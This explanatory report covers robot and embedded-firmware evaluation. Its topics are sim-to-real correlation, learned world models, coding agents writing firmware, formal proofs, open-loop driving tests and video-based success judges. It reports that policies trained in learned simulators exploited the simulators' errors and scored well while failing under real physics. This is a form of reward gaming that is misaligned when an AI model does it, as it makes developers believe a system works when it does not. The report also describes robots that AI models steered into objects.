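Engineers can check a simulator at several levels. They can weigh the objects and measure the friction, send the same commands to the simulated and the real arm and compare the movements, and run the same policies in both and compare how often they succeed. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. *GroundedDream* (2026) points out that a simulator with small errors at each step can still rank policies wrongly, because the ranking depends on how whole attempts end. The final check should use trials that were not used to tune the simulator.

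*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran this last kind of check on a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Five systems performed the same 45 tasks in simulation and on a real table, with the objects in matching positions. Four were vision-language-action models trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent that used GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, to write code to move the arm and one of the other four models to grasp objects.

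| System | Successes in simulation (of 45) | Successes on the real arm (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 | 7 |

The ranking is the same in both columns, but simulation overstated success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. A large part of the error arose because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. Weighing the bin might have prevented much of this error. GR00T put a single object into the simulated bin in all nine attempts and into the real one in three.

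Researchers usually summarise such comparisons with two numbers. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is 1 if real success rises in a straight line with simulated success and 0 if there is no linear relationship. It was 0.90 here. A simulator that always gave half the real success rate would still have an r of 1, so r does not show whether the simulated rates are accurate. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it and note the largest real difference in success. They then average these differences across all the policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time and the simulator swaps the first two, the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. Swapping the last two gives 0.27 because their real success rates are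 further apart. Hickok's simulator had an MMRV of zero, although with only 45 tasks the uncertainty interval extends to 0.17.

Even the physical half of the test did not fully measure speed, because the time limit excluded the seconds a model spent computing, while the arm held still. The winning agent typically needed 197 seconds per attempt, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5 alone. It might not rank first if the objects were on a moving conveyor belt.

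Other studies also found that simulation ranks policies well but predicts their success rates poorly. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in eight of nine comparisons, but simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Simulation can also understate success. In a dish-stacking task from *SimFoundry* (2026), three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real attempts but in only 64%, 34% and 0% of simulated ones. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and real success on two tasks, with simulated success never higher than real success. Developers therefore cannot correct simulated success rates by subtracting a standard amount.

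High correlations from only a few policies are also weaker evidence than they look. For the dish-stacking task, r is 0.88, but with only three policies it would have to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

A simulator that works for one robot may not work for another. SIMPLER, an influential set of simulated tests, did well in its original study, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024). *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators with 1,115 attempts on real robots, using five newer policies and nine tasks. The average correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.79 for REALM. SIMPLER's correlation fell to 0.09 when the researchers reworded the instructions. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) also tested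 SIMPLER's environments with five trained models and found moderate agreement, equivalent to ranking eight of ten pairs of models correctly.

In the three-way comparison, the better simulators also made policies fail for the same reasons as on real robots. On real robots, unfamiliar objects caused the most trouble, followed by changes in layout, while changes in lighting and image quality did little harm. Only REALM reproduced this order. Briefly training the policies on REALM's own scenes raised its correlation from 0.79 to 0.88, but too much training of this kind can hide how a policy handles unfamiliar situations.

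Chance also affects the real results. Each policy in that comparison made only about 45 real attempts per type of change, too few to distinguish policies of similar quality. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026), the real trials showed with confidence which of two policies was better on only two of five tasks. The simulation results matched the real ones on one of those two.

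### Learned world models as test environments

Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work, especially if it includes soft objects or liquids. Some teams instead use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. The policy chooses each action from the predicted images, so the test is still closed-loop.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such a system, built from Google's video generator, Veo, and compares its predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. The system ranked eight versions of a policy accurately on familiar tasks, but it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt one policy most, with a correlation of 0.86. Unfamiliar objects to pick up did the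 most harm, and new backgrounds did more harm than extra objects on the table.

World models also allow tests that would be dangerous with real people. The team used image editing to add hazards to scenes. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it left a pair of scissors on the keyboard when told to close a laptop. The real robot behaved the same way when the team recreated the scenes with props. This is a strong use of simulation because physical tests can confirm the failures it predicts. A predicted success gives little evidence about hazards that nobody added to the scene.

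The Veo system still struggled with contact, particularly with small objects, and in one video a new object spontaneously appeared. Each test lasted only eight seconds, and people had to judge the results. *RoboWorld* (2026) uses a language model to evaluate the results. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched RoboArena's and took 100 hours of computing time on a data-centre chip.

Some of the highest correlations come from easier tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 with real success for six policies. Its world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policies never had to respond to a predicted image. This open-loop test cannot show whether small errors in the images would cause a policy to choose the wrong actions. *ProWorld* (2026) uses a closed-loop test and still reports 0.95, for three policies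 on four tasks. Correlations vary widely between world models, from 0.48 to 0.99 across the six listed in *BWM* (2026), which measures them against a conventional simulator instead of real robots.

The most worrying error a world model can make is to predict success for an action that fails. World models are trained mostly on recordings of successful attempts, which contain few dropped objects. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the actions in successful recordings, for example by opening the gripper too early, then carried out the changed actions to see which ones failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a published world model rated 79% of 484 such failures as likely successes. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes the same problem after failed grasps. According to *GroundedDream*, the error is largest for weak policies, which makes them look closer to strong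 ones than they are.

In Xu and colleagues' main test, training on the confirmed failures cut the share of failures that the model rated as successes to 30%, but it raised the share of real successes that the model rejected from 31% to 38%. On a physical arm that moved a cup, a model given extra training on successful attempts alone predicted apparent success in 27 of 30 failed attempts. Two models whose extra training included confirmed failures did so in 10 and 12. On a group of longer tasks, the model rated almost everything a failure both before and after this training, so it missed few failures but could not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

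A simulator's errors are more dangerous when it is used for training, because training searches for behaviour that scores well and may find behaviour that exploits those errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes policies for a four-legged robot that were trained in several learned simulators and then tested in a conventional physics model. A policy trained in the original simulator scored 2.07 in that simulator and fell in 10% of the physics tests. Policies from three rebuilt versions scored higher, between 3.79 and 5.13, but fell in every physics test. Policies from the two most damaged simulators never fell, because they stood still whatever the command. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator that ranks familiar policies correctly may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits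 its errors. The simulator's agreement with physical trials therefore needs checking again when the policy changes substantially, which requires more physical trials.

### Conditions that nobody simulated

Companies disagree about whether most of the learning happens in simulation or on physical machines. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) argues that tests on hardware take too much manual work and that failures are slow to find and costly to recover from. It proposes turning one physical task into many simulated variations. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, draws on eight years of field data from Burro, a maker of farm robots, and points to conditions no simulation had predicted, such as sensor interference and greenhouses that change over time. Each company has a commercial interest in its position, since World Labs builds simulators and Burro has the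 field data.

The two positions are compatible. Simulation is better at exploring variations of a known failure. Once engineers know that a greenhouse changes, they can simulate a thousand versions of it, more than any field test could cover. But a simulator contains only the conditions that its builders included or that appeared in its training data, so field work is better at finding new kinds of failure.

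Shared records of real failures would help both simulator developers and those who test physical robots. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with the AI platform Hugging Face that gives researchers access to more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments. The partners plan to offer 10,000 hours of testing and publish every attempt, including failures. Simulator developers could replay those attempts and check whether the simulated robot drops the same objects.

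## Can AI coding agents write software for machines?

A simulator that fails in the same way as the real machine would also help coding agents. These agents do well on ordinary software largely because they can check their own work. Suppose an agent writes the code that applies a 10% discount on the shopping site. It runs a test in which a price of 100 should drop to 90, but the code returns 110. The agent finds the wrong sign in the line identified in the error report, corrects it and runs the test again. Each round takes a few seconds, and a failed attempt does no damage.

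Machines run on firmware, the software inside their control electronics. An agent can write firmware on an ordinary computer and compile it into instructions for the machine's chip. The compiler rejects misspelt names and missing brackets, but it cannot check whether a motor will turn the right way, which depends on the wiring and the parts around the chip. An agent that works through a text terminal cannot see the motor or press a button.

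### A light sensor that reads zero

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a fault that such an agent would miss. The program has to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and ordinary light every second and report both readings. It switches modes by writing to the sensor's registers, small memory cells in which single bits turn functions on and off. The agent's program wrote the wrong bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode.

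The compiler reported no errors because code that writes the wrong bit is still valid. Running the program did not reveal the fault either, because it printed 0 for ultraviolet and 45,000 for ordinary light, and a working sensor would also read zero ultraviolet indoors. The agent found the fault only when it could change the light. It set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500, saw that the program still printed 0, corrected the bit and repeated the test before submitting.

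The agent did this in EmbedGym, a simulated workbench. Its emulator imitates the chip instruction by instruction and runs the same compiled program that an engineer would load onto a real board. EmbedGym also includes models of 41 parts, such as sensors and displays, a circuit simulator, and simulated wireless connections. The agent can set a physical quantity, perform an action such as pressing a button, or read the state of a part, each at a chosen time on the emulated chip's clock. An earlier benchmark, *EmbedAgent* (2025), on which models did poorly, also used a simulator, but only to grade finished programs, so agents could not experiment with it.

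### Three levels of feedback

Zhao and colleagues gave eight models 598 tasks on four types of chip and graded the programs with hidden tests. One test sets a temperature sensor to 31 °C, presses a button a second later, and checks the number on the display, the alarm light and the printed text. A program passes only if every check succeeds. Each model attempted each task at three levels of feedback, for 14,352 attempts in all.

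When the agents saw only the compiler's messages, 99.7% of their programs compiled, but 19.9% of those failed the hidden tests, so the overall pass rate was 79.9%. Letting the agents run their programs and read the printed output raised the pass rate by only 0.9 points. They fixed 7.1% of the tasks but broke another 6.1% that had passed before, because readings from idle sensors misled them. When the agents could change the inputs and inspect the parts, the pass rate rose to 89.1%.

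Interactive testing had the largest advantage over printed output when programs depended on changing physical inputs. In tasks with analogue inputs such as knobs, 29% of the programs that had failed with compiler messages alone worked when the agent had printed output, and 83% worked with interactive testing. For programs that exchange messages over a network, whose logs already include the other side's replies, the figures were 21% and 27%.

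After the code first compiled, 30 more steps raised the pass rate by 18.2 points with interactive testing but only 4.5 points with compiler messages alone.

Interactive testing still left 501 failures, and in 96.8% of them the agent had tested its program with changing inputs. In 43.1%, the agent overlooked a bug that showed in the simulator's output. In another 34.9%, the agent had tried only normal inputs, not the unusual one that caused the failure. Most of the rest ran out of steps or money.

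### What the simulated workbench leaves out

To check the simulator, Zhao and colleagues loaded physical boards with 30 of the programs that had passed in simulation and 30 that had failed. The results matched the simulator's for 59 of the 60 programs (98.3%), including all 30 that had passed. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of programs that pass in simulation could still fail on a board.

The one disagreement involved an electronic compass. According to its datasheet, the compass chip holds its readings until the program has read all three axes. The agent's program read only two, so in simulation the heading froze at its first value. The chip on the physical board was a compatible copy that did not hold its readings, so the faulty program appeared to work. A team that tested only on that board could have shipped a program that fails if the factory fits the original chip.

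The part models reproduce the registers, command sequences and conversion formulas described in datasheets. Agents wrote these models from datasheets and existing driver code, and the whole process took 4.6 minutes of human work per task. Zhao and colleagues describe no models of loads, wear or moving mass. EmbedGym can therefore confirm that a program sends a motor the right signal at the right millisecond, but not that the motor can lift a 20 kg box, that the gears have no play or that the arm stops before it reaches someone. The high agreement with physical boards applies to devices such as a keypad lock and a water-level display, where little moves.

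### Tanks, heaters and doors

A benchmark by García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, simplifies the electronics and simulates the plant instead. The firmware runs on an emulated chip and exchanges short text messages with a simulated process, for instance "SENSE TEMP 47" in one direction and "ACT HEATER OFF" in the other. There are five tasks:

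- **Water tank:** the pump starts below a level of 30 and stops above 80. In between it stays as it is, and it stops if no valid reading arrives for a second.
- **Heated chamber:** the heater starts below 47 °C and stops above 52 °C, or from 50 °C if the temperature is rising. The chamber must never exceed 56 °C.
- **Pressure vessel:** the compressor must not run while the door is open or the vent is open, or before both sensors have sent valid readings.
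- **Mixing tank:** the heater may run only when the tank is full enough.
- **Filter tank:** the controller filters the water until three readings in a row are clear, waits at least 0.4 seconds and drains the tank. If the water turns cloudy again, it starts over.

Tests of a controller have to include the plant, as the heated chamber shows. Suppose the hot heater warms the chamber by another 5 °C after it switches off (an invented figure). If the controller waits until 52 °C to switch it off, the chamber reaches 57 °C and exceeds the limit, even though each command looks reasonable. Switching off at 50 °C keeps the peak at 55 °C.

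Seven models attempted each task three times under four feedback conditions, 420 runs in total. The table shows how many runs passed.

| Feedback | All models (of 105) | GPT-5.4 (of 15) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One submission, no testing tools provided | 37 | 13 | 4 |
| One submission after the agent's own tests | 39 | 14 | 4 |
| Pass or fail after each submission | 48 | 15 | 8 |
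| Detailed error messages after each submission | 56 | 14 | 10 |

Testing tools alone made almost no difference, and the gap between 37 and 39 could easily be due to chance. The agents had to choose their own tests, which could easily miss the difficult cases. On the water tank, for example, an agent may check that the pump starts at a low level and stops at a high one, but not that it keeps its state in between or stops when the sensor stops sending readings. Results improved more when the agents learned from the hidden tests, which did include such cases, that something was wrong. This fits the failures in EmbedGym, where agents often had the means to find a bug but tried only normal inputs.

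García-Carrasco and colleagues label each failure by the stage at which it occurred, so their results do not show how many came from stale readings, door interlocks or timeouts. The results by task give a rough idea. When the agents relied on their own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed the pressure vessel task, which includes a door interlock, in all three runs. The smaller Qwen models, which people can run on their own computers, mostly failed it. Under the same test condition, only GPT-5.4 passed the filter tank task, in two of three runs.

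Newer models have since overtaken these and would probably score higher. The benchmark also leaves out much of what a physical controller must handle. García-Carrasco and colleagues say that only real hardware can fully show the effects of sensor jitter, communication delays, watchdog behaviour and start-up disturbances, and they plan to move on to hardware-in-the-loop tests.

### A robot dog and a drone

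*Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could help people program physical robots. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, had a day to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball, and only one team of four could use Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks, against six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished. Most of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors, where much of the online advice was wrong.

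The team with Claude also caused the most dangerous moment of the day. It told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot and switched it off before it hit anyone. The program did what the team had asked for, so a test would have caught the mistake only if it included the table. The same team trained its software to recognise a green ball, and the robot then had trouble finding the ball on green artificial grass.

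Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did most of this work by itself. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that it completed the four tasks that both human teams had finished in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball, but its pushes were poorly controlled. A researcher with more robotics experience managed to program this task.

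The time savings are so large that the small number of trials hardly matters, but the savings apply to connecting and programming an off-the-shelf robot that can already walk. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens without that built-in ability. Language models are far too slow to command the joints directly. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, and the models produced 0.2 to 0.4. A coding agent can avoid this problem by writing a controller, which then runs at full speed without the model. In simulation, several models wrote controllers that balanced a four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, the full length of the test. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

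Feedback also mattered on simple problems such as balancing a pendulum. The first attempts of newer Claude models were mostly no better than those of older ones, but the newer models did better on later attempts, after seeing how the first ones failed. Only a few models reliably balanced the simulated robot on the first attempt. It started afresh after each fall, whereas a physical robot would really have fallen each time.

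Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real four-legged robot that kept its balance by itself. Claude Opus 4.6 classified a small rubbish bin as out of the way, then walked the robot into it and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

A drone test ended in a similar way. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, models had to write software that finds a person in an office and follows them. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, split the job into five parts and used coding agents to help build a working solution as a baseline. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the baseline on four parts in its best of ten runs, but on only three on average. It beat the baseline at detecting and following the person, but failed at building a 3D model of the office from video.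 On the real drone, errors in that 3D model carried over into the software that worked out the drone's position and route, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. Before one submission, Fable 5 built its own simplified simulation to test its code and caught some easy bugs.

### What a proof about code covers

A test shows that a program works for the inputs someone tried, while a formal proof can cover every possible input, including the unusual ones that agents forget to test. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026), an article for the trade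 site DevOps.com, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. A computer can check every step, so nobody needs to read them.

The proofs cover 239 small programs that Google uses to test these libraries with random inputs. They show that the compiled programs exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. This holds for inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

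Proofs like these would be valuable for a machine, since a crash at the wrong moment can drop a load. But a gripper program that commands 147 newtons for a 20 kg box does not crash, and the box still slips. A proof that a program finishes also doesn't usually show that it finishes within a millisecond. Engineers would have to state the grip and timing requirements separately, and for the grip they would also need equations for friction.

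Every proof also depends on assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of research on software-controlled machines, distinguishes guarantees about a mathematical model from guarantees about the actual system. A guarantee about the model holds for the system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true.

Tools that verify industrial controllers usually assume that whole numbers can be as large as necessary, but *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) shows how an ordinary chip can violate this assumption. On small control chips with a limit of 32,767, multiplying a sensor reading by 100 overflows when the reading exceeds 327. Suppose a tank's level sensor gives readings from 0 to 1,023, and the program converts them to a percentage by multiplying by 100 and dividing by 1,023. A reading of 950 means that the tank is 93% full. But multiplying 950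 by 100 gives 95,000, which is too large, so the chip stores 29,464 (95,000 − 65,536) instead. The program then calculates a level of 28%, and an alarm set to sound at 90% does not sound. A proof that the alarm always sounds above 90% would therefore not hold on this chip, even if it were valid for unlimited whole numbers.

A proof needs the range of each input as well as the chip's number size. When Dantas and colleagues added only the number size, their tool raised false alarms for 54 of 123 real controller programs and found no real defects. The analysis had included sensor readings that the hardware cannot produce, such as −32,764. All 54 false alarms disappeared once they also specified the input ranges. They did find real overflows in programs written for the purpose, but conclude that such defects are rare in publicly available code.

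A controller also never exits, so a proof has to cover every future cycle of its loop. The tool does this by induction. It shows that the first few cycles are safe, and then that any run of safe cycles of that length is followed by another safe cycle. This works well for arithmetic, but it can be inconclusive when a program contains counters that carry values from one cycle to the next.

A sensor's readings can be wrong even when its range is specified. A proof that MCAS pushed the nose down whenever its sensor showed too steep an angle would have been correct for Lion Air flight 610, but the aircraft would still have crashed. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on resilient machines, reports that few methods connect a specification to the compiled program on real hardware, which makes it hard to know whether proved properties hold in use. Anthropic's proofs close part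 of this gap because they cover the compiled code. Engineers still have to test the remaining assumptions on the machine, including how accurate the sensor is and how the processor behaves when hot.

### Weak models or missing feedback?

EmbedGym's results give a rough estimate of how many failures come from missing feedback. Agents failed 20.1% of attempts when they had only compiler messages and 10.9% when they could test interactively, so missing feedback accounts for a little under half of the failures. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the eight models, the failure rate fell from about 7% to 1.8%, so missing feedback accounts for nearly three quarters.

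Better feedback can partly make up for a weaker model. With interactive testing, GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, passed 89.0% of tasks for about a quarter of a cent per task. Grok 4.6 passed 89.5% with compiler messages alone, at about 30 times the cost. But Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the weakest model, passed only about three quarters of the tasks with interactive testing, well below GPT-6.1 Sol's pass rate without it. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' benchmark, the smallest Qwen model passed no tasks, whatever feedback it received.

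An agent's success also depends on knowledge of the hardware. *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development* (2026) describes tests on real boards in which models were unreliable on their own but nearly always succeeded when given short instructions written by human experts. A team can supply such instructions without waiting for a better model.

When engineers can write down and simulate how firmware should behave, coding agents fit the work poorly mostly because they lack feedback and knowledge, and teams can supply both. With the robot dog and the drone, the models' weak grasp of space and movement was also part of the problem. Claude could not control the ball even though it had a real robot to experiment with, and Fable 5 misread an office it had seen on video. More feedback might help with both.

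Feedback on loads, friction and wear is harder to supply, because no datasheet describes every box that a warehouse arm will lift. A coding agent can discover in a simulated circuit that a motor turns the wrong way. To discover that damp cardboard slips, it needs either a simulator in which an engineer has included damp cardboard, or a real arm and boxes to test it on.

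## Do LLM evaluation and monitoring tools work on robots?

Tools that test and monitor language models can also miss the effects of damp cardboard, because a box can slip without any change in the text they record. *How to Evaluate LLMs and Agents* (2026), a guide from LangChain, which sells such tools, combines them in a loop of testing, release and monitoring. Each tool relies on an assumption that usually holds for text but often fails for a machine.

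| Tool | Assumption | On a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluation set | One output does not change the next input | Each movement changes what the cameras see next |
| Model judge | The record shows whether the task succeeded | Video shows positions but not force or heat |
| Trace | Calls and text explain the result | Motors, loads and temperatures affect the result too |
| Prompt iteration | Trials are cheap and repeatable | Trials take minutes and wear the parts |
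| Text guardrail | The words reveal the harm | Harm depends on force, speed and position |

### Small average errors and bad driving

A fixed evaluation set is an open-loop test, in which a model's output doesn't affect its next input. This is fine for a chatbot that answers single questions, but it can miss important differences between models that steer a car. Two such models that are each wrong by 1° on average get the same score on recorded images. If one errs to the left and right in turn, ten times a second, the car stays within 10 cm of its path. If the other always errs to the left, a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, travelling at 35 km/h, is 1.2 metres off course after two seconds and nearly 3 metres after three.

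Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested how well error on recorded drives predicted success at reaching a destination in 45 models that steered a simulated car. Among the models with smaller errors, the correlation between error and success had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The magnitude rose to 0.77 when the test set included images from cameras pointing 30° left and right, which resemble what a car sees after drifting off course.

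In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found cases where open-loop and closed-loop tests favoured opposite designs. They compared planners, the programs that choose a car's path, in a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path. The closed-loop score measures how well it drives among simulated cars that can brake for it. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

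| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM, simple rules more than 20 years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid, rules plus a neural network | 84 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 80 |

IDM sometimes chooses a different lane from the human driver, which lowers its score only in the open-loop test. PDM-Open predicts the human's path very well without any information about other vehicles, but in closed-loop tests its errors compound and it can leave the road. PDM-Hybrid scores well on both tests, but its neural network adjusts only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the simulated car never uses. Its high open-loop score therefore comes largely from predictions that don't affect its driving.

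### Better open-loop scores

Newer open-loop tests measure simulated collisions, lane departures and progress instead of distance from the human driver's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree and −1 if one reverses the other. Across seven planners, ρ between distance errors and closed-loop scores was −0.36, too weak to rule out chance. Between scores on NAVSIM, one of the newer tests, and closed-loop scores, ρ was 0.90.

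That second figure comes from only eight planners, and some still ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive, a very cautious planner, was third in NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises driving too slowly. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of a single planner, its own, and those with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests.

A compromise called pseudo-simulation comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before the test, software reconstructs each recorded scene in 3D and generates camera images from places the car might reach after four seconds. The planner makes one plan from the real images and further plans from the generated ones. Its combined score is

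score = s₀ × (Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2σ²)

Here s₀ is the score for the first plan, sᵢ is the score for the plan from generated position i, and dᵢ is the distance from that position to where the first plan would have taken the car. With the default σ² of 0.1, a position 0.1 metres away counts about twice as much as one 0.4 metres away, and one 5 metres away counts for almost nothing. The test therefore shows how well the planner handles the situations its own plan is likely to lead to.

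Across 83 planners, pseudo-simulation scores had a squared correlation of 0.8 with closed-loop scores, compared with 0.7 for the best open-loop method. Pseudo-simulation also needed only a sixth as many interactions with the simulator as the closed-loop test. These improvements are useful for choosing between planners. But the closed-loop scores also came from a simulator, which gave every planner the exact positions of the other cars, so the correlation does not measure how well pseudo-simulation predicts driving on real roads.

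### The arm that never starts

Researchers have measured the same problem on physical robot arms. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the errors of 82 trained policies on unseen recordings with the results of 930 attempts by a cheap arm to put a ball in a basket. The kind of policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position.

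A test set made from demonstrations cannot contain this failure to start moving, because the person operating the arm always started. The recordings did contain a pause before the first movement. When Cowling cut that pause from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, although the errors on recordings showed no improvement.

Part of the mismatch arises because Cowling measured the errors over different numbers of steps for different policies. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared more fairly because he scored both over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations each, their errors were almost equal, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved.

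Once SmolVLA did move, lower error correlated with higher success (ρ = −0.81). *The Great March 100* (2026) also reports that lower prediction error correlated with better results on physical tasks across three models. Tests on recorded data can measure part of a robot's skill, but they miss failures that begin outside the recordings.

Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, looked for a measure that could replace physical trials. They tested 281 policies in about 1,700 attempts to grasp a network cable with a five-fingered hand and plug it in. Of 67 measures computed from recordings, only five reliably tracked success at plugging in the cable. All five described how short and smooth the planned path was, and they worked only within one family of policies. None tracked success at grasping, probably because grasps fail at first contact, which recordings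 cannot reproduce. They recommend using such measures to shortlist policies for physical trials.

### What a log cannot show

Developers of driverless cars often replay a recorded drive with a new planner in control. The log contains only what other people did in response to the original driver, so it can't show how they would have responded to a different action. Suppose the recorded car drove at 50 km/h with another car behind it, and the new planner slows to 30. In the replay, the car behind keeps its recorded speed and closes a 15-metre gap in 2.7 seconds. The replay ends in a crash that an attentive driver in the car behind would have avoided.

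Li, Zhao and colleagues (*AETHER*, 2026) measured how common such false crashes are by running four planners through 656 simulated episodes, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that could brake. When the cars could brake, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end crashes. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

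Replay can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe. If the new planner cuts in front of another car, the replayed car continues on its recorded path. Wang and colleagues point out that a real driver might brake or swerve and cause a different crash.

Simulating traffic that reacts to the vehicle removes both errors but requires assumptions about how people drive. *Apollo World* (2026) tested a driving system in dense traffic with simulated drivers of different temperaments. The system crashed in 2.1% of cases with the most cautious drivers and 15.6% with the most aggressive. Li and colleagues did not test whether their simulated traffic behaves like real drivers. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) reports that a model that closely imitates recorded traffic is not necessarily better at reacting.

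Replay may still be good enough for choosing between planners, though its collision counts are much less trustworthy than its rankings. Li and colleagues got the same ranking with both kinds of traffic, although planners next to each other in the ranking scored too closely to tell apart. *NAVSIM* (2024) found that its open-loop scores matched closed-loop results about as well when the closed-loop traffic was reactive as when it was not.

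Camera images also become unreliable when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues mark a moment as trustworthy only if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of that path, depending on the planner, and within 10° of the recorded direction. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic met this condition. Poor images might have contributed to the rest, so Li and colleagues report those collisions separately.

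The same limits apply to robots that work beside people. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) explains that scoring a robot against a fixed record of human behaviour fails because the person and the robot adapt to each other. If a robot arm offers a worker a box one second later than in the recording, the worker may wait, step closer or reach for it.

### Can a model tell whether the robot succeeded?

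A model judge for a robot uses video of the attempt to assess whether the robot completed its task. LangChain cites a test in which strong model judges matched human judgments of chatbot answers more than 80% of the time. Judging robots is harder because the detail that shows whether the robot succeeded may be a few pixels wide or invisible.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when most attempts are failures. One specialised judge had a published accuracy of 81% on a set in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it classified all 30 failures correctly but also classified 28 of the 30 successes as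 failures.

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether parts touch or fit, no judge exceeded 0.60. Judges often labeled unclear attempts successful. In one attempt, the gripper's jaws never closed, but from one camera the grapes appeared to be between them. The judge labeled the attempt a success even though it also had two other views that showed the grapes still on the table.

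A judge at this level is a poor monitor for a reliable robot. Suppose it recognises 90% of successes and 64% of failures, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A robot that makes 10,000 movements with 100 failures would appear to succeed 89.5% of the time, although its actual success rate is 99%. The judge would miss 36 failures and raise 1,054 alarms, of which 990 would be false.

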